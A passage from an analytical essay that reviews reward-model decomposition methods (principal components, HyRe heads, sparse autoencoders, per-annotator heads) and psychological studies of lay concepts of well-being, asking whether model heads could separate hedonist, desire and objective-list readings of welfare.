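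These components depend little on which answers people preferred. Principal component analysis works from the products zz<sup>T</sup>, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers turns z into −z, which leaves the product unchanged. Apart from a correction for the average difference, the components would be the same if choices were reversed at random. They show how pairs of answers differ. People's preferences enter mainly through the network, which had already learned from such preferences, and through the later choice of components.

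Luo and colleagues tested what the components had captured by scoring the first 100 on test sets for particular qualities and noting which did best on each. These are the results for five qualities with the smaller network.

| Quality of the answer | Ordinary reward model (%) | Best component (%) | Which component |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6 | 79.8 | 9 and 26 |
| Storytelling | 66.2 | 82.5 | 12 |
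| Linguistic creativity | 81.7 | 88.5 | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1 | 88.1 | 34 |
| Humour | 69.0 | 96.4 | 9 |

Each test set had a little over 80 comparisons. If 100 components had guessed at random, the best would typically have scored about 64 per cent, so chance does not explain the 96.4 per cent for humour. But the researchers chose and scored the components on the same examples, and the same component scored highest for humour and user-friendliness. It may respond to something that helps with both, such as a chatty tone, so the name "humour component" describes only a test it did well on.

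Only eight of the 2,048 components ranked first for any of these qualities or the four broader categories. Luo and colleagues say that they didn't examine each component by hand and that the last hundred might be noise. They also didn't check whether any component merely tracked the length of an answer. They could name components only after qualities of writing or broad categories such as safety and reasoning, so they would not have recognized one that tracked a theory of welfare.

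### Heads trained on the same preferences

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) trains 100 heads on the same preferences, so the heads have to fit the labels, unlike principal components. Two of the three researchers behind DivDis worked on the paper, but its method has no term that rewards disagreement. It helps keep the heads different by adding the output of a fixed random network to each head's output.

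The method, called HyRe, then adapts to a new user from a few labelled examples. Each head gets a weight proportional to e<sup>−m</sup>, where *m* is the number of mistakes it makes on those examples. A head with one mistake gets about 20 times (e<sup>3</sup>) the weight of a head with four. HyRe combines the heads' predictions using these weights.

Lee, Williams and colleagues describe the heads as capturing different valid interpretations of the data. They tested this by adapting the heads to 32 datasets, each meant to represent a different aspect of human preferences. The datasets have names, but the researchers did not name the individual heads. A mixture of heads could predict a hedonist's choices even if no single head represents hedonism.

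One test used comparisons that favour helpful answers and others that favour harmless ones. With equal weights, the heads agreed with 66.3 per cent of the helpful choices and 50.9 per cent of the harmless ones. Reweighting them towards harmlessness raised agreement on the harmless choices to 57.7 per cent and lowered it on the helpful ones to 64.2 per cent. A model retrained on harmless choices scored 73.3 per cent on them, so reweighting closed less than a third of the gap between the equally weighted heads and the retrained model. The differences between the heads have something to do with harmlessness, but the heads don't contain anything close to a classifier of harmlessness alone.

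Luo and colleagues got a less encouraging result with the same kind of heads. They used HyRe to adapt 100 heads of each type, with five examples for each of the five qualities in the table. They also included heads with random weights, a control that few decompositions have. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

| Heads | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary head | 71.4 | 84.4 |
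| Heads trained on the same preferences | 72.1 | 83.2 |
| Random heads, uniform weights | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| Random heads, bell-curve weights | 77.1 | 87.5 |
| Principal components | 90.0 | 93.1 |

The heads trained on the same preferences did not do meaningfully better than a single head. Their accuracy also stayed the same to three decimal places across 20 sets of examples, as it would if all the heads gave nearly identical answers. Lee, Williams and colleagues warn that reweighting achieves nothing when heads collapse like this, and that they can't guarantee it won't happen. Researchers choose how strongly the random networks push the heads apart, and this choice may explain why the two groups got different results.

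The results for random heads are a reason to be cautious about naming the components. With the smaller network, the better set of random heads achieved about 72 per cent of the principal components' improvement over the single head, although nobody had trained or selected the random directions. Both networks had already learned to predict preferences, so even a random direction captures some of that information. With an ordinary chatbot as the network instead, random heads with uniform weights scored 63.0 per cent, worse than the single trained head's 74.6. The random heads were a control for adaptation, and the table of best components has no equivalent control, so we can't tell how high the best of 100 random heads would have scored on humour.

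HyRe also failed to help on four standard datasets in which the kind of input changes, including one of wildlife photographs. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that HyRe's heads vary in ways that help when preferences conflict but not when the kind of input changes. Unusual lives could involve both problems, since readers may disagree about Colin and his story is also unlike anything in the source data.

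### Topics and tone

Sparse autoencoders, which break representations into many features, have provided more descriptive names for patterns in preference data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used them to describe seven collections of human feedback without deciding beforehand what to look for. They distinguish the preferences a collection could reveal from those its annotators express. For example, if both answers in every pair are equally long, no amount of feedback can show whether people like long answers. Ordinary life stories are similarly limited in what they can show about pleasure and satisfied desire.

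Many of the reported preferences concern tone. Movva, Milli and colleagues found that Reddit users favour informality and jokes, while annotators in two other collections mark both down. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which examined six collections, reports that just five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal. Its example concerns formatting, namely whether an answer has several paragraphs with headers. A finding from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, is closer to a conflict of values, as users there tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers.

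Some features have names that sound like values. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used GPT-4o to name the features because there were too many to interpret by hand. It presents one feature for calculation and programming, and another for ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Language models have also described features of random networks convincingly, so names like these need a random control before they count as evidence of values.

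*SparseRM* (2025) took its feature names from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. The task was to prefer true answers to false ones, but the paper counts only four of the ten most prominent features as directly concerned with whether statements are correct, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks". The other six include "Concluding or summarizing statements".

The most carefully checked names come from Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. They studied reward models made of several heads, called experts, and a router that sets how much weight each expert gets. They trained five experts on answers to Reddit questions, which they had sorted into academic, professional, cooking and fiction, but didn't use these categories in training. They then named each expert after the most common category among the 50 questions routed most strongly to it, and checked the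 name on another set of questions.

With conventional training, only 60.8 per cent of the questions routed most strongly to an expert belonged to the category that expert was named after. This rose to 84.8 per cent when the researchers rewarded decisive routing, balanced use of the experts and differences between the experts' preferences. The experts were then also 5.6 percentage points better than average at judging answers in their own categories. A question about why Norse paganism died out in the Marvel comics, where Thor really exists, went mainly to the fiction expert.

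Wang and colleagues averaged these results over three training runs and report that changing the routing weights changes preferences in the expected way. But the categories are topics, and the router receives only the question, so it can't separate people's different reasons for preferring one answer to another. If it were applied to life stories, it might send farmers to one expert and nurses to another, even though both experts could apply the same theory of welfare.

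### One head per person

Researchers usually combine several people's labels by majority vote, but *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that the results may be inconsistent, with one sentence labelled as hate speech and a similar one not. The paper's model instead predicts each annotator's labels separately, which preserves each person's consistency and the systematic differences between people. It matched or beat the usual methods on seven subjective tasks. Its uncertainty also corresponded better to how much people disagreed.

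Majority voting on welfare labels could produce a theory that none of the judges holds. Suppose a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist judge the six unusual lives. A head trained on their majority verdicts would learn that a life goes well if it meets at least two of the three theories' conditions. Training one head per judge would keep the three theories separate.

That works only because the judges labelled the unusual lives. Annotator heads disagree because they are trained on labels from people who disagreed, whereas DivDis or ACE heads all fit the same labels and disagree on cases that nobody has labelled. If the three judges labelled only lives like Ana's and Tom's, their labels would be identical, and any disagreement between their heads about Marcus would come from the training rather than from the judges.

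One person may be unable to decide whether Marcus's life goes well because she is drawn to two readings. Two heads might capture her indecision, but a head trained on her labels would reflect only her final choice. Two hedonists may also disagree about the old doctor because one thinks his work gave him more enjoyment than the other does. Heads trained on their labels would differ without representing different theories.

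Researchers can therefore know whose labels a head predicts without knowing why that person chose them. A head for annotator 17 might reflect her theory of welfare, a high standard for what counts as "going well", or fatigue. Researchers can at least ask her about her reasons, but a DivDis head has no corresponding annotator to ask.

Grouping people is a step towards named concepts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and trains on the clusters. This predicted labels better than majority voting or separate models for each annotator. For welfare, hedonists should end up in one cluster if people label enough disputed lives, since a hedonist and a desire theorist agree about only two of the six kinds. Everyone agrees about ordinary lives, so clusters based on those would mostly reflect how careless or strict the annotators are. Movva, Milli and colleagues connect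 people to named features directly by learning how much weight each annotator gives to a set of subjective features. This improved predictions in one collection.

Heads trained on everyone's pooled labels can sometimes approximate individual people. Lee, Williams and colleagues simulated people who divided points in a square along different straight lines, then trained heads on the pooled labels. The average of the heads approximated the consensus, and individual heads came closer to individual people as the heads became more varied. The training data in that simulation contained the conflicts, unlike the ordinary life stories.

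### No direct test on welfare

None of these studies trained disagreeing heads on welfare labels and tested whether the heads separate into pleasure, desire and objective-goods readings. Freire and colleagues used labels close to welfare but did not train competing heads. Lee, Williams and colleagues trained such heads on preferences between chatbot answers and did not name the individual heads.

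A direct test would require changes to the existing datasets. Raters would have to judge how well a life is going, because if they were asked about pleasantness, any answer that departed from the pleasure reading would be a mistake. Researchers would also have to keep the cases on which raters disagree, at least for the final test, and include lives in which the three readings conflict.

A smaller test, which needs no new training, could use the component that Freire and colleagues found to score many stories of each of the six kinds. If the component tracks pleasure, people like Marcus, Dee and Pavel should score higher than people like Colin, Ruth and the old doctor. If people like Colin, Dee and the old doctor score highest, it more closely tracks satisfied desire, or the word "wanted".

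## Whether people themselves separate pleasure, desire and objective goods

A head can match a human distinction only if people make that distinction. People may not judge lives in three different ways, even though philosophers have separate names for the theories of pleasure, desire and objective goods.

### What philosophers choose

In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, asked philosophers which theory of well-being they accepted or leaned towards, and let them choose more than one. Of the 967 who answered, 53 per cent chose objective lists, 19 per cent desire satisfaction and 13 per cent hedonism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. About 75 per cent chose exactly one of the three. Judging from the published percentages, only about 4 per cent chose more than one, and the rest gave some other answer.

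Philosophers distinguish the three theories and disagree about which is right, so some philosophers would support a head that matched any one of them.

In the same survey, 13 per cent of 1,642 philosophers said they would enter the experience machine and 77 per cent said they would not. The 13 per cent who would enter may not be the same people as the 13 per cent who accept hedonism. Unlike "How well did Marcus's life go for him?", the question "Would you enter?" is about what to do rather than about welfare. A hedonist might refuse because her children need her, and a desire theorist might enter because nothing else would give him what he wants.

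### Entering the machine and leaving it

Anyone who enters the experience machine also gives up the life they know. Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, best explains why most people refuse. If he is right, their refusal is weak evidence about whether reality matters to welfare.

Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave it. Among those told nothing about their life outside, 54 per cent chose to leave. The figure was 13 per cent among those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

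The prison result shows only that students wouldn't go to prison for the sake of reality. The other two results are more informative, because people who cared a great deal about reality should mostly want to leave. But with about 24 students in each group, the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that leaving the machine would also mean losing friends and family, whom the students could care about without being biased towards the familiar. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that psychological biases, now including risk aversion, may explain the choices.

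In later experiments, Weijers changed Nozick's story in steps. Removing irrelevant details raised the share of people who favoured the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do, instead of what the reader would do, added 12 points. In the last version, the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine without knowing it, which removed the status quo and added another 12 points. Status quo bias therefore seems to be one influence among several, although making the changes in a different order might have divided the 40 points differently.

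The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes an "expertise objection" to this line of research, which holds that the judgments of trained philosophers count for more than those of students. Philosophers have thought longer about such cases, but most also first learned of the experience machine as a famous refutation of hedonism.

 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also lists moral concerns among the things that can distort people's answers.

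This affects which head to choose. A person who rejects the pleasure head by labelling Marcus's life as going badly may be reacting to the tank, the doctors' secrecy or the loss of his old life. A researcher could also show her one version of the case in which Marcus was born in the machine and another in which he asked to enter it. If her label changes, her first one was a poor reason to reject the pleasure head.

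### Happiness, well-being and the good life

People's answers depend on the wording of the question as well as the story. The Brains Blog's *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* describes an early experiment by Dan Haybron in which people read about a man who thinks his life is going well when it is going catastrophically badly. They judged that he was happy but lacked well-being.

Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, tested more terms. In two of their studies, a man feels cheerful only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him before and after learning this. His feelings had the most influence on the ratings for every term, but the deception lowered ratings of "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life" more than ratings of "happy". Two further studies combined good and bad feelings with good and bad circumstances. Feelings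 again had a much larger effect than circumstances, though circumstances still had a sizeable one. None of the four studies varied whether the man got what he wanted.

Jonathan Phillips, Joshua Knobe and colleagues found that people's judgments of whether someone is happy depend partly on whether they think the person is morally good, even among academics who study happiness. Fan Yang, Knobe and Yarrow Dunham found that moral character affected judgments of happiness but intelligence did not.

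One explanation is that moral goodness is part of the ordinary concept of happiness. Kneer and Haybron's *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* argues instead that people take extreme wickedness as a sign of psychological dysfunction. A reader who thinks that a cruel man must be miserable underneath can rate him as less happy and still be a hedonist.

To separate these explanations, *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (Kneer and Haybron, 2023) used examples of wrongdoing that the person's society approves of, which is a weaker sign of a disturbed mind. Bad character then made a large majority of participants much less inclined to say that someone had a good life, but did not affect whether they judged him happy. Researchers who want labels for welfare should therefore avoid asking whether someone had "a good life", because a head trained on the answers might learn to detect virtue.

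### All three count, but misery counts most

In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues tested all three theories together. They had found no earlier experiment that did. In their first study, 1,253 online participants each read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. The stories varied either his happiness, his success or whether he had wanted that career, and kept the other two favourable. Participants rated how well his life went for him from 1 to 7.

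| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Satisfied desire | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Happiness, satisfied desire and success each affected the ratings, and happiness had the largest effect. But most of that effect came from the difference between low and neutral happiness. From neutral to high, the ratings rose by 0.90 for happiness, 0.99 for satisfied desire and 0.77 for success. Participants seem to have thought that misery is especially bad, not that pleasure is worth far more than other goods. They also rated Richard no lower when he had wanted a different career than when he had wanted nothing in particular.

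The unhappy version doesn't test pleasure alone. In the painter's story, Richard is sad because he feels that he never lived up to his promise, which sounds like a frustrated ambition. Some of the fall in his rating may therefore be due to an unfulfilled desire rather than a loss of pleasure.

In the second study, 1,128 participants read about people whose happiness conflicted with one of the other goods. For example, Jenny either enjoys teaching ballet in a small town but still longs to be a famous ballerina in Paris, or has the life in Paris she always wanted but is unhappy. Average ratings were 5.57 for happy but unsatisfied people and 3.71 for satisfied but unhappy people. They were 5.02 for happy but unsuccessful people and 3.89 for successful but unhappy people.

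Bronsteen and colleagues can't be sure that Jenny is as happy in one story as she is satisfied in the other, so they put more trust in a regression on how happy, satisfied and successful participants thought each person was. Happiness had the largest weight. The weight of satisfied desire was 0.09 in the stories that set happiness against desire but 0.41 in those that set happiness against success, so the regression doesn't give a stable estimate of how much desire counts.

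Turning these ratings into binary labels would hide the weight participants gave to desire and success. If the labels were based on whether the average rating was above the midpoint of 4, every version with a happy person would be labeled "going well" and every version with an unhappy person "going badly". The labels would fit the pleasure reading perfectly, so a researcher who wants heads to separate the readings should keep the ratings.

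Most readers probably give weight to more than one theory, so a separate head for each judge would mostly produce blends of the theories. Each participant rated only one story, so the averages alone can't rule out three camps that each judge by a single theory. If about 56 per cent of readers judged only by happiness, 25 per cent by success and 19 per cent by satisfied desire, and each took off five points when their condition failed, the average falls would be close to those in the table. But the ratings within each version would then have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, averaged over the nine groups, even if readers in the same camp always agreed. The published standard errors imply only about 1.1.

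Neither study included anyone like Colin, who has a satisfied desire and nothing else. The unhappy people in the studies who got what they wanted were also successful. The experiments therefore don't show how people would judge the case that best identifies a desire head.

### Beliefs about well-being

Another approach is to ask people directly what well-being consists of. In *Measuring Lay Conceptions of Well-Being*, McMahan and Estes (2010) developed a 16-statement questionnaire, the Beliefs about Well-Being Scale. They used *factor analysis*, which looks for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. The scale has four groups of statements, about experiencing pleasure, avoiding negative experience, self-development and contributing to others.

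The first two groups split hedonism into pleasure and the avoidance of suffering, and the last two resemble parts of an objective list. No group covers getting what one wants, but people may still consider desire important, because factor analysis can group only the statements that researchers supply. The split within hedonism shows that people who value pleasure aren't always the ones who mainly want to avoid suffering, so some people could resemble a head that responds only to suffering.

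McMahan and Estes, in *Hedonic versus Eudaimonic Conceptions of Well-Being*, also found that when they took both sides into account, only beliefs on the self-development and contribution side predicted people's reports of their own well-being. This result isn't evidence that one theory of welfare is true.

The three theories are harder to find when people describe happiness in their own words. *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* reports how 2,799 adults in cities in 12 countries defined it. The most common psychological definition was inner harmony, and the most common definition about circumstances was family and social relationships. Relationships appear on many lists of objective goods, but inner harmony isn't quite pleasure or satisfied desire. A head that tracked inner harmony would match none of the three theories, though people in all 12 countries would recognize it.

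### One kind of well-being or several

Psychologists have a related dispute about whether, in real lives, *hedonic* well-being, which covers pleasant feelings and often satisfaction with life, is distinct from *eudaimonic* well-being, which covers growth, purpose and good relationships. In 2018 Fallon Goodman and colleagues compared a standard measure of hedonic well-being with PERMA, Martin Seligman's measure of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Among 517 adults, scores on the two measures had a correlation of 0.98 after correction for measurement error. Goodman and colleagues concluded that the measures capture the same type of well-being.

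Seligman replied that he had never offered PERMA as a rival type of well-being. He regards its five parts as building blocks, so it is unsurprising if together they predict overall well-being. Both measures also include questions about positive emotion, which guarantees some overlap.

Two things can be very highly correlated and still be different. Children's ages and school years rise together almost perfectly, but a child can skip a year. If two scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.98, about 6 per cent of people will be above average on one and below average on the other.

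Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, used measures closer to the three theories. They asked people to list the six things they most wanted in life and to rate how far they were fulfilling each. They also measured feelings, life satisfaction, eudaimonia, and "Rich and Sexy" well-being, which covers wealth, sex, beauty and status. Their three comparison studies had 504, 303 and 406 online participants.

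Unreliable questionnaires make correlations look too small, so they corrected for this with

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second)

The last column below gives the share of people who would be above average on one measure and below average on the other, assuming scores on both follow bell curves.

| Measures | Corrected correlation | Opposite sides of the average (%) |
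|---|---|---|
| Feelings and fulfilled desires | 0.71 | 25 |
| Fulfilled desires and eudaimonia | 0.66 | 27 |
| Feelings and eudaimonia | 0.62 | 29 |

The five types still shared one strong general factor, which accounted for about 72 per cent of their variation. But they related differently to other things, such as open-mindedness, which had a correlation of 0.45 with eudaimonia, 0.12 with feelings and 0.07 with fulfilled desires. Margolis and colleagues conclude that findings about one type may not hold for another.

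Eudaimonia scales are an imperfect measure of the objective list. Margolis and colleagues point out that a widely used one, the Psychological Well-Being Scale, includes statements about being pleased with one's life and about the demands of everyday life getting one down. These statements concern satisfaction and mood. The scale also leaves out creative achievement, which many philosophers would put on the list.

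Their own eudaimonia scale is closer, but it still asks people to rate themselves, and questionnaires of that kind can't separate the theories when the person is deceived. Marcus, in his tank, would report that he had fulfilled his dream and realized his creative potential. He would score well on feelings, desires and eudaimonia, although his life went badly according to two of the three theories.

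### How often ordinary lives separate the theories

Most of the conflicts between pleasure and desire that make up the 25 per cent are slight, and involve people near the average on at least one measure. With a correlation of 0.71, only about 8 people in 5,000 would be in the top fifth for feelings and the bottom fifth for fulfilled desires, and about 8 more would show the reverse pattern.

Complete correlation is therefore an idealization, but a collection of clearly good and clearly bad lives would come close to it. A researcher could search for the few informative lives. Readers can picture these lives without learning strange rules, which gives them an advantage over experience machines.

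She would still need labels for them, and the experiments suggest that those labels would change with the question and the framing. It is safer to choose a reading in advance and compare a head with it than to treat a crowd's verdicts on unusual lives as the truth. The verdicts can still show how many people would accept the head's outputs.

### Versions and hybrids

Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) treats each of the three theories as a family, and versions within a family can imply different judgments about the same life. Each of these stories distinguishes two versions of one theory.

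| Family | Story | Goes well on | Goes badly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | An injury left Nils without bodily pleasure, but he took quiet delight in his garden every day. | Pleasure as an attitude of enjoyment | Pleasure as a sensation |
| Desire | Ivy wanted above all to marry Leo, and did. She never learned of his second family, and would not have married him if she had. | Actual desires | Informed desires |
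| Objective goods | Vera was rich, beautiful and famous. She had no friends, learned little and made nothing. | Wealth, beauty and fame | Friendship, knowledge and creativity |

The division within desire theory matters because few philosophers now accept the simple version. Bronsteen and colleagues note that a thirsty person isn't better off for drinking liquid soap she mistakes for lemonade. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires someone would have if she knew the relevant facts. A head that marked Ivy's life as going badly might look like a failed desire head but still follow the version that more philosophers defend.

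The choice of list also affects the comparison between philosophers and the public. Bronsteen and colleagues represented objective goods mainly by professional success and fame, which Margolis and colleagues would place on a different list from virtue, friendship and creativity. The small-town ballet teacher belongs with Marcus if success counts, because she then has neither objective goods nor her wish, but with Pavel if friendship and useful work count. Lay people's modest interest in fame therefore doesn't show that they reject the theory that 53 per cent of philosophers favour.

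Some theories of well-being that look like new rivals may belong to an existing family. Social scientists often treat well-being as satisfaction with one's life as a whole. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant (2025) argues that this view is indistinguishable from a global desire theory, the kind Parfit applied to the addict case. Margolis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between life satisfaction and satisfaction with how far one's desires are fulfilled. This fits Plant's claim but can't establish it, for the same reason that a correlation of 0.98 didn't settle the dispute over PERMA.

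Some theories are hybrids of these families. Fanciullo (2020) describes "objective hedonism", on which only enjoyable experiences contribute to well-being, but the worth of what a person enjoys also makes a difference. Dee and Pavel both enjoy their lives, so a pure pleasure head should score them about the same. A head that follows objective hedonism should score Pavel higher, because Pavel enjoys languages and teaching, which are worthier than the sweets and game shows Dee enjoys. On yes/no labels, this head might look like an unreliable pleasure head, but its scores would be consistently higher for people who enjoy worthier things.

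A head that fits none of the three simple readings may therefore still follow a distinction that philosophers defend. But each extra version of a theory adds another chance of a false match. With two versions of each theory, the earlier figure of about 22 per cent for four coin-flip heads rises to about 39 per cent if the comparisons are independent. It rises less if versions of the same theory usually agree.

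A head might also follow a distinction that nobody has named but that people accept once they hear it. Many readers may never have separated getting what they want from believing they have got it, yet they see the difference at once in the story of the climber who wasn't first to the summit. To test this, a researcher could explain the head's rule to new readers and ask whether the difference could matter to how well a life goes. Other readers should get an equally polished explanation of a decoy rule, such as whether a story tells events in the order they happened. If they accept the decoy just as readily, the first group's acceptance of the head's rule is only weak evidence that people recognize the distinction.
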